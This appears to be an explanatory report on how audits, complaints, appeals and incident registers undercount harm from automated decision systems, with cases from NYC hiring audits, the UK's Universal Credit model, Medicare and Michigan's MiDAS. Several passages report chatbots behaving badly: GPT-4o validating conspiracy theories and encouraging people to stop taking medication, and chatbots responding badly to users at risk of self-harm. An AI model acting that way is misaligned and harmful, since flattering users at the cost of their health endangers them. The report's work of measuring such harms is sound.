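New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have each tool independently audited within a year of using it, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares groups by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. It reports the share of each group that the tool selected or, if the tool scores applicants, the share that scored above the median.

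The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city had no public repository. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, of which 53% had at least one published impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together.

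Auditors must disclose how many applicants they left out because their race or sex was unknown. Some race or sex data was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

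Gerchick and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds for each group to see how much the missing information could matter. They assumed that all the unlabelled applicants belonged to the group, and that the tool had either rejected or selected all of them. Suppose another 100 people applied in the example above without giving their sex. The women's selection rate could then range from 40 / 200 (20%) to 140 / 200 (70%). If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4, compared with the published 0.8.

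Across the audits that allowed this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unlabelled applicants belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show how often a published ratio that looks acceptable depends on what happened to people left out of the calculation. They don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

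Employers and auditors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Some audits used invented data, and in one type a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. They recommend that auditors publish bounds, along with the selection rate of applicants who didn't disclose their race or sex. Auditors already have the data to calculate that rate, which could narrow the bounds.

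### The UK's Universal Credit model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) left characteristics out of its analysis when too few people had answered questions about them. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can request a repayable advance to cover their costs until the first regular payment. The DWP uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk, and staff review the high-risk ones and decide whether to pay.

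The Public Law Project, a charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness analysis from February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but redactions hid details such as which age groups fared worse. The department hadn't analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. It said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" about these characteristics because its safeguards covered everyone.

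DWP's assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It tests only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act, age, which the department could calculate from dates of birth. Data on the other characteristics came from an optional questionnaire, and the department analyses such data only if at least 70% of claimants have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". The response rate among claimants flagged by the model was below that threshold.

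The department also compared claimants by nationality, whether they claimed as a couple and whether they had reported an illness. It warned that none of these could stand in for a protected characteristic, because a couple may not be married and a reported illness may not meet the legal definition of disability. In the table below, a value of 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood that the model flagged a request | Likelihood that staff refused a flagged request |
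|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is based on few people, since those aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more informative. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff refused a much smaller share of their flagged requests.

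DWP considers it reasonable to flag a group's requests more often if staff also refuse a larger share of those flagged. By that standard, the model did badly for people aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals, and the department promised to retrain it. The standard is questionable for nationality, because if fraud were more common among requests from non-UK nationals, a model that was equally accurate for both groups would flag more of their requests, and staff would refuse the same share of each group's flagged requests. But the figures also mean that, for every hundred requests from each group, staff approved more than twice as many flagged requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals.

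The second column of figures also has a weakness. The department counts a flag as correct when staff refuse the request, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success for the model. Two precautions make this measure less circular. Staff don't see the risk score or know that the model sent them the request, and they also review a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk.

The department sees "minimal concern" about discrimination and says the model remains proportionate. A person makes every decision, a refused advance doesn't end the Universal Credit claim, and the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. Among requests that the model flagged and staff approved, the median delay was one day. These points suggest that being flagged does little harm to most genuine claimants, but they don't show whether the harm falls more heavily on one race or sex, and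 a median reveals little about the longest delays.

Critics say the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can't rule out discrimination it hasn't measured. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning to a parliamentary committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the benefits justified the anti-fraud algorithm, after the department disclosed that the algorithm had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. The department replied that "real people always make the final call". Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* treats nationality, relationship status and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability, a view the department rejects in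 its assessment.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. According to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department shared classified information with it indicating that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. That is useful evidence about the model's inputs. But a model can still flag one nationality more often if it relies on other details that differ between the groups, so the published ratio of 2.27 still needs an explanation.

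In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that the Department for Work and Pensions doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

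The 70% threshold is a reasonable precaution against publishing misleading figures, especially because the department applies it separately to flagged claimants. In the disability example, 79% of all claimants had a label but only 67% of those who had wrongly lost a payment did, so a separate check would have found that group below the threshold. But when the department leaves out a characteristic, the public learns nothing about it. The department could have published worst-case bounds, or followed up a random sample of flagged claimants who hadn't answered the questionnaire.

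### Choosing a fix without all the labels

Tomar's benchmark tests whether missing group labels change which mitigation (a model change meant to reduce disparity) an analyst would recommend. The results appear somewhat reassuring. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the analysis with complete labels changed it more often, in 53.8%.

So the recommendation was unstable even when no labels were missing. With that much random variation, the benchmark can't isolate the damage from hiding labels, and its results don't show that hiding them makes the choice more reliable. Averaging many reruns reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct the error that arises if people without labels differ from the rest, because every rerun leaves out the same people.

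Choosing a mitigation also requires less information than measuring a disparity. Suppose one change to the benefits tool would reduce the true gap between disabled and other claimants to 4 points and another would reduce it to 7. If missing labels halve both measured gaps, to 2 and 3.5 points, the agency will still choose the better change. But if it has promised to keep the gap below 3 points, it will wrongly report that it has done so.

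## Complaints, appeals and reports from affected people

An auditor who lacks group labels usually still has a list of everyone the tool scored. A monitor who relies on complaints has only the people who came forward. Before a wrongly stopped payment can become a complaint, the claimant has to:

- notice that something is wrong. A stopped payment is obvious, but a job applicant whom a screening tool ranked too low gets the same rejection as everyone else;
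- connect the harm with a decision that someone could have made differently, instead of assuming that they filled in a form incorrectly;
- know where to report it, and reach someone who recognises what the complaint is about;
- have the proof, such as payslips from a former employer, and the time to present it before the deadline;
- believe that complaining won't make things worse. The claimant still depends on the agency for the next payment and may fear a wider investigation.

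Losses multiply here too, so small differences at each step can produce a large gap in complaints. If 90% of the people in one group who reach each of the five steps get past it, 59% of those harmed will complain. If 70% do so in another group, only 17% will. The first group will seem to suffer 3.5 times as much harm even if both suffer equally.

New York City relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found this approach ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was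 told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations of the rules in the same set, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. These findings do not prove that any tool discriminated.

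The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including clearer filing instructions, but declined to research the low number of complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misdirected. Clearer instructions will help applicants who already suspect a tool, but not those who have no way of comparing their result with anyone else's.

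### Why the share of appeals won is not an error rate

Appeals may be better evidence than complaints because someone examines each case and rules on it, but the share that succeed can overstate the share of decisions that were wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case have more reason to. Suppose an agency's AI tool stops 1,000 payments, 200 of them wrongly. Half of those 200 claimants appeal, as do 20 of the other 800, and the tribunal decides every case correctly. It overturns 100 of 120 decisions, or 83%, although only 20% of the stoppages were wrong. The tool's error rate across all its decisions is different again, because it also counts payments that wrongly continued, and nobody appeals against those.

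Medicare Advantage shows how much this matters. These are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US public programme for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before paying for a treatment. The percentages below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the last two counts are calculated from them.

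| | Number in 2024 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Fully or partly denied | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Fully or partly overturned | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

The overturned denials are 81% of appeals, 9% of denials and 0.7% of all decisions. If we count every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right, between 9% and 98% of denials were wrong. The range is wide because nobody ruled on the 3.6 million denials that patients didn't appeal. Even the lower limit is uncertain because, as KFF points out, a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the right paperwork.

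The trend suggests that insurers would have overturned many more denials if people had appealed them. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. This evidence is only suggestive, because insurers also changed which treatments needed approval.

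The appeal rate alone doesn't indicate how strong the unappealed cases are. Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate of the large insurers (1.6%) and the lowest share of appealed denials overturned (51%). In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, a low appeal rate instead went with a high success rate in 2022. Patients appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26% of the appeals. Few appeals with a high success rate could mean that only people with excellent cases appealed, or that wrong denials were common and hardly anyone challenged them.

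There is little evidence on who appeals. Insurers report their totals by contract, so we can compare insurers, but we can't tell from them whether poorer, sicker or Black patients appeal less often. The totals also combine denials that involved AI with those that didn't. A federal pilot is collecting more detailed figures by plan and type of service in 2026.

### The 90% claim about nH Predict

The most often quoted error rate for an AI tool in this field is an allegation. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth accuses them of overriding doctors' judgments with a model that they know "has a 90% error rate". The *Order* (2026) of 9 March from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota names the program as nH Predict and summarizes the allegation that the companies used it to deny coverage in breach of patients' insurance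 agreements.

No court has found that the 90% figure is correct. Hilton's *Minnesota judge* reports that the judge dismissed the negligence and consumer-protection claims but let a breach-of-contract claim continue. The court has since ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about the tool, but HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that this ruling doesn't decide the merits. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about a possible defence to one of the claims for damages, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). A month later, Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) explained that social-media posts presenting the 90% figure as breaking news concerned a lawsuit from 2023.

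The documents may eventually show how often the tool was wrong, which a success rate on appeal can't do.

### Michigan checks the cases nobody appealed

Michigan is unusual because officials reviewed the cases of people who hadn't appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties, which could reach four times the disputed amount. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 4,955 fraud findings from this period went through appeals. The unemployment agency then reviewed the other 62,784.

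| Fraud findings without an appeal | Number | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The review reversed about 44,000 findings, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) confirms. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, counting successful appeals would have missed about nine in ten of the wrong findings.

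The success rate on appeal would have misled in the other direction, by overstating how often the agency was wrong. A state audit found that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of misrepresentation cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) described this as a 92% error rate. The review of unappealed cases found an error rate of 70%, which is 22 points lower.

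A different figure, 93%, also became well known, partly through Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It came from an early stage of the re-review, when officials had examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone. By the end of the re-review, the rate for such cases had fallen to 85%, so the first batch was not representative even of the computer-only cases.

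A reversal didn't necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 70% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not sustain, and the share of people who owed nothing may be much lower.

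Some findings were also reversed because proof was missing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for only part of it could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. Federal officials later disallowed this method, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to get. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.

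Open Minds reports a second audit finding, that in 2014 the agency failed to give adequate notice to people accused of fraud, who then couldn't appeal in time. Their failure to appeal therefore didn't mean that they accepted the accusation. Neither of the agency's announcements compares groups of claimants, so the review doesn't establish which groups' wrongful fraud findings were least likely to reach a judge.

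Michigan had to examine every file because each person was owed a correct decision, but a monitor can estimate the error rate from far fewer files. A random sample of 400 unappealed cases would have put the reversal rate at about 70%, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. Recording each person's district, age or race would also have allowed a first comparison between groups, although a small group would need a larger sample.

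### When staff report on a patient's behalf

Sometimes someone other than the affected person files the report. Many hospitals ask staff to record errors, injuries and near misses, so a patient's harm enters the data only if an employee notices it and decides to write it down. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* (Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies led by Thomas, which found that staff were significantly more likely to report both harm and near misses for white patients than for Black patients.

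Quayson, Alston and Fabbri (2023), in *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity*, examined 2,405 safety reports about obstetric and gynaecological patients at a Denver hospital. They found little difference between each racial or ethnic group's share of the reports and its share of the hospital's patients.

| | Share of patients | Share of safety reports |
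|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 61% | 60.7% |
| White | 17% | 18.1% |
| Black | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Asian | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Race or ethnicity missing | 1% | 2.9% |

Only the differences for Asian patients and patients with missing data were statistically significant. The abstract says that staff filed fewer reports than expected about patients who declined to give their race, but the figures indicate that they filed more.

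Proportional reporting is reassuring only if the groups suffer harm equally often. Quayson and colleagues cite national research that puts Black women's risk of severe complications in childbirth at two to three times white women's. Suppose Black patients at this hospital experienced safety events at twice the rate of everyone else. They would then account for about 25% of the events, so 13.3% of the reports would mean that staff reported events involving them less than half as often as events involving other patients. The national research may not apply to every kind of safety event in one hospital. Still, the table is compatible with serious under-reporting of harm to Black patients, as well as with even-handed reporting of equal harm. Quayson and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have under-reported events involving patients of colour.

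The reporting channel also affects which problems a hospital learns about. Fong, Boxley and colleagues (2024), in *The Maternal Voice*, read 866 reports about maternity patients at two large US hospitals. Some were safety reports written by staff, and others were based on patient feedback. The reports included the patient's words or views about equally often for Black patients (32%) and white patients (31%). But among the reports with the patient's words or views, 41% of those about Black patients were staff safety reports, compared with 29% of those about white patients.

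The two channels covered different problems. Staff safety reports contained 39 of the 42 falls, while all 16 delays in diagnosis or treatment appeared in patient feedback. A hospital that analysed only the staff reports would have missed those delays, at least as patients described them. The study did not count harms that nobody reported, so it can't show whether either channel favours one group.

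### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of people

The comparison in the Denver study can be turned into a formal test. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask when excess reports from one group are good evidence of excess harm. Their method requires each group's share of the affected population. It works without data on how many harmed people stayed silent, as long as someone can justify a limit on how much the tendency to report varies.

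The central quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It can exceed 1 because people may also report when no harm occurred. If 100 people in a group suffer a harm and the database receives 30 reports from that group, the group's ratio, ρ_G, is 0.3, even if some of the reports are inaccurate. Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population.

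By the ratio rule, a group's rate of reporting divided by the whole population's equals its relative risk multiplied by ρ_G / ρ. By Bayes' rule, the same quotient equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. So:

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × (ρ_G / ρ)

Now suppose the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the population does, so that ρ_G / ρ is no more than b. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, then:

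relative risk ≥ β / b

For example, if a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and files 35% of the reports, β is 1.75. If the group files at most 25% more reports per harm than average (b = 1.25), its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than applicants in general.

An analyst who checks the database after each new report has many chances to mistake a fluke for a pattern. Dai and colleagues therefore use tests that remain valid under continuous checking. In one of them, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 for each group and repeatedly bets that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of the population. If the gambler is wrong, the money doesn't tend to grow. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its $1 has become $290. If two groups are over-represented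 by the same factor, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men were at particular risk.

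This was a success on real reports, but the test was easier because doctors' case studies had already suggested which side effect to look for and the analysis took place years later. VAERS also doesn't depend on patients alone, since manufacturers and health professionals have a duty to report.

The mortgage test used real US loan decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The applicants fell into 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one simulation, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those with the weakest finances. In another, everyone who was refused complained. In a third, the people with the weakest finances complained most.

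With β at 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.65 to 1.70, even in the simulation where most complaints came from people who hadn't suffered the harm in question. However, to detect a relative risk of 1.2 while allowing for a group that files 50% more reports per harm than average, an analyst has to set β at 1.8. In the first simulation, this higher setting raised the average from 638 reports to more than 16,000.

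In all three simulations, the chance of complaining depended on an applicant's finances and never directly on race, sex or age. None tested what happens when members of a harmed group stay silent because they distrust the lender or don't know that the database exists.

In the benefits example, group B (the rural claimants) makes up 20% of the people but only 30 of the 270 recorded wrongful stops, or 11%. Its share of reports is 0.56 times its share of the population, so the test gives no grounds for flagging it at any β above 1, and more data would only strengthen that result. Yet the group's true relative risk is 15% / 7%, or 2.1. The equation still balances because group B produces only 0.10 reports per harm, compared with 0.39 for the whole population, and 2.1 × (0.10 / 0.39) is about 0.56.

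An analyst who assumes that everyone reports equally (b = 1) could flag the wrong group. City claimants make up 80% of the people and 89% of the reports, so their share of reports is 1.11 times their share of people. With β at 1.1, enough reports would lead the test to conclude that city claimants suffer at least 10% more harm than average, when they suffer 29% less. Using the correct b for the city, 1.56, reduces the lower bound to 0.71 and removes the false conclusion.

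The limit b helps prevent monitors from mistaking frequent reporting for frequent harm, but it does not protect a group that reports rarely. Group B would pass a threshold of β = 1.2 only if more than a quarter of its wrongful stops reached the monitors, instead of a tenth. A flag can therefore be good evidence of a problem if b is well supported, but the absence of a flag is not evidence that a group is safe. To adjust for underreporting, an analyst has to estimate how reporting differs between groups, which takes further data or assumptions.

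### The case for collecting reports anyway

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that reports from the public should be an integral part of evaluating AI after release. Under its proposal, people affected by a particular system report their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outsider (such as a regulator or charity). By contrast, the entries in a database of news stories about many AI systems rarely add up to a description of how any one system behaves.

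They argue first that users discover problems nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Users posted examples of it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. This happened without a formal reporting system, but likes and reposts on Twitter served a similar purpose by showing that many people had met the same problem.

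Dai and colleagues recognise that this example was unusually favourable, because the behaviour seemed to affect all kinds of users and was easy to illustrate in a funny or alarming post. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines, but the company made no comparable public response. The obvious explanation is that the problem was harder to fix, though Dai and colleagues also suggest that separate personal stories are less persuasive than a visible pattern. A purpose-built system could collect reports of problems that would never go viral because they affect few people or are tedious to explain.

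The second argument is that institutions respond more readily to patterns than to individual cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint in its public database to the company, which must reply. Researchers have found troubling trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. VAERS, by contrast, is designed to find side effects that people report unusually often, and it has found several. FairFare, a project that pools ride-hailing drivers' pay data, helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation.

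The paper also argues that people who live with an AI system's decisions should be able to object after its release, just as citizens in a democracy can object to a government throughout its time in office. Most efforts to give the public a say in AI concern how developers build a system. The paper borrows Scott's idea of legibility to suggest that combined reports could reveal details that a central evaluation misses.

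That works only for people who report, which the paper lists as a limitation. Some people will find reporting too burdensome or never learn that they can do it, while others may flood the system with false reports. A developer can ignore the findings or keep them private, and an outside administrator may run out of money. Dai and colleagues treat these as problems to solve through design and testing, and say that no public system of this kind for AI is in mainstream use yet.

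The objections are strongest when someone uses reports to compare groups or estimate how common a harm is. They matter less for finding new problems, since a few detailed reports can be enough to show that a medical note-taking tool confuses medication schedules. An administrator who also wants to know how common a problem is has to verify a sample of the reports and follow up with some of the people who never filed one.

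## Public registers of AI incidents and device failures

Three public registers collect accounts of harm from AI systems. All three rely mainly on the news because legal duties to report such harm are still narrow. A case can therefore be recorded even if the person harmed never complains, provided a journalist writes about it.

Members of the public send news articles, court filings and social-media posts to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. A research assistant assembled much of the early collection by searching Google for keywords and opening promising links in the first three pages of results. AIID advises users to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies)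 also combines public submissions with editorial review. It also found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of AIID reports each, while most contributors had submitted only one. Most contributors send in articles they come across in their ordinary reading, so AIID's contents depend partly on what a few people happen to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates most of this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of the world's incidents.

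### What counts as one incident

AIID editors require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, after which new coverage is likely to become a separate incident. One harm that leads to a court case can therefore count once in AIID and several times in the OECD's monitor.

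Some harms are hard to divide into separate incidents or to date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, ask whether this was one incident or a separate incident for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm came into use and when the harm ended.

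The rules matter even more for evidence about groups. If a source reports a statistical disparity without identifiable events, AIID's editors file it as an "issue" instead of an incident. A news story about one rural claimant who lost a flat after the benefits tool stopped their payment could be filed as an incident. A study showing that the tool makes three times as many mistakes about rural claimants would remain an issue until someone traced the disparity to particular decisions.

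### Six filters

A case has to reach the register before an editor can apply any rule to it. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters along the way. The table follows two of their examples, with some details added for illustration.

| Filter | A US chatbot gives a shocking reply | A credit model penalises certain postcodes |
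|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The user reads it on the screen | Each applicant sees only an ordinary refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | The chatbot obviously wrote the reply | Applicants blame their income or the loan officer |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The user takes a screenshot | The lender keeps the scores and later replaces the model |
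| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The screenshot goes viral and the company responds | Nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates |
| Capture: the register picks up the report | Contributors see the English-language coverage | Any coverage is in another language |
| Scope: the report fits the register's definition | There is a specific event and an identifiable victim | A bare statistical disparity would be an AIID "issue" |

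A register may list an incident for a chatbot reply that upset one person but none for a credit model that denied loans to thousands.

Mengesha and colleagues rate a harm as likely to enter a register if it is sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and suffered by a vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking person. They also rate fatal crashes of self-driving cars as likely to enter, because a regulator investigates them. They give bias cases that reach the courts a moderate chance, and slow, diffuse harms to marginalised or remote people a low chance, especially in unregulated fields where organisations have reasons to keep quiet. These ratings are plausible, but they are judgements without probabilities attached.

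### Chatbots and self-harm

The registers mostly miss cases in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users seek support. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often this happens among US users.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual OECD cases, without duplicates or general stories | 1 | 3 |
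| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated undesired chatbot responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The other six AIID entries for 2025 were three safety tests and three general stories. AIID gained only one or two individual cases for each million undesired responses. This rate is not the chance that a death would enter the register, because most of the individual cases concern actual suicide or self-harm, which is much rarer than an undesired response.

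Nobody publishes a count of these conversations, so the researchers estimated the number. They started with the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who are in the US, then scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot and every month.

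They then multiplied by the share of undesired responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests of successive models. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

Undesired responses rose by about two thirds, but the number of conversations tripled, so harm per exposure (here, the share of conversations with an undesired response) fell from 60% to 33%. An analyst who counted only AIID entries would have seen a sixfold increase and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

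Errors in the user numbers hardly affect this fall, because the harm and exposure estimates are based on the same conversation counts. The fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. Applying those results to other companies' chatbots is a large assumption, but even if those chatbots made up 40% of use and had stayed at 60% throughout, the combined share would still have fallen to about 44%.

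More seriously, the tests may not resemble real conversations. OpenAI used "challenging" conversations, so the 60% figure, and the millions of undesired responses estimated from it, may be too high for ordinary ones. Models also differ in how much they deteriorate over long exchanges. Mengesha and colleagues describe their confidence as medium. Using error ranges they chose by judgement, they put 59% weight on rising exposure with falling harm per exposure, 10% on a worsening rate, and the remaining 32% or so on no clear classification.

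### Language, slow harms and missing voices

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that three countries account for 60% of AIAAIC's incidents. AIID's incidents mostly involve systems from American companies, and its top sources are American and European newspapers. Some of this concentration may come from differences in how much AI countries use, but the registers can't show how much comes from differences in reporting.

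The largest study of cases involving children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It classified 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These registers rely mainly on English-language sources, and the study didn't record the country of each incident, so it couldn't measure how uneven the coverage was.

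Sexualisation was the most commonly recorded specific harm to an individual child, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm. A fake nude image spreading through a school is an event that parents, police and journalists can all recognise, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce such an event.

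Slow harm can also go uncounted when the incident does reach a register. In one case, a fourteen-year-old had a relationship with a chatbot over several months before dying by suicide. The researchers classified the individual harm by its reported outcome, loss of life, so the case doesn't add to the count of psychological harms. They recorded the earlier relationship only in a separate code for how the system had failed.

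No incident in the collection includes a child's own account. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms described every case, so the collection includes only harms that mattered to at least one of them.

### What companies disclose

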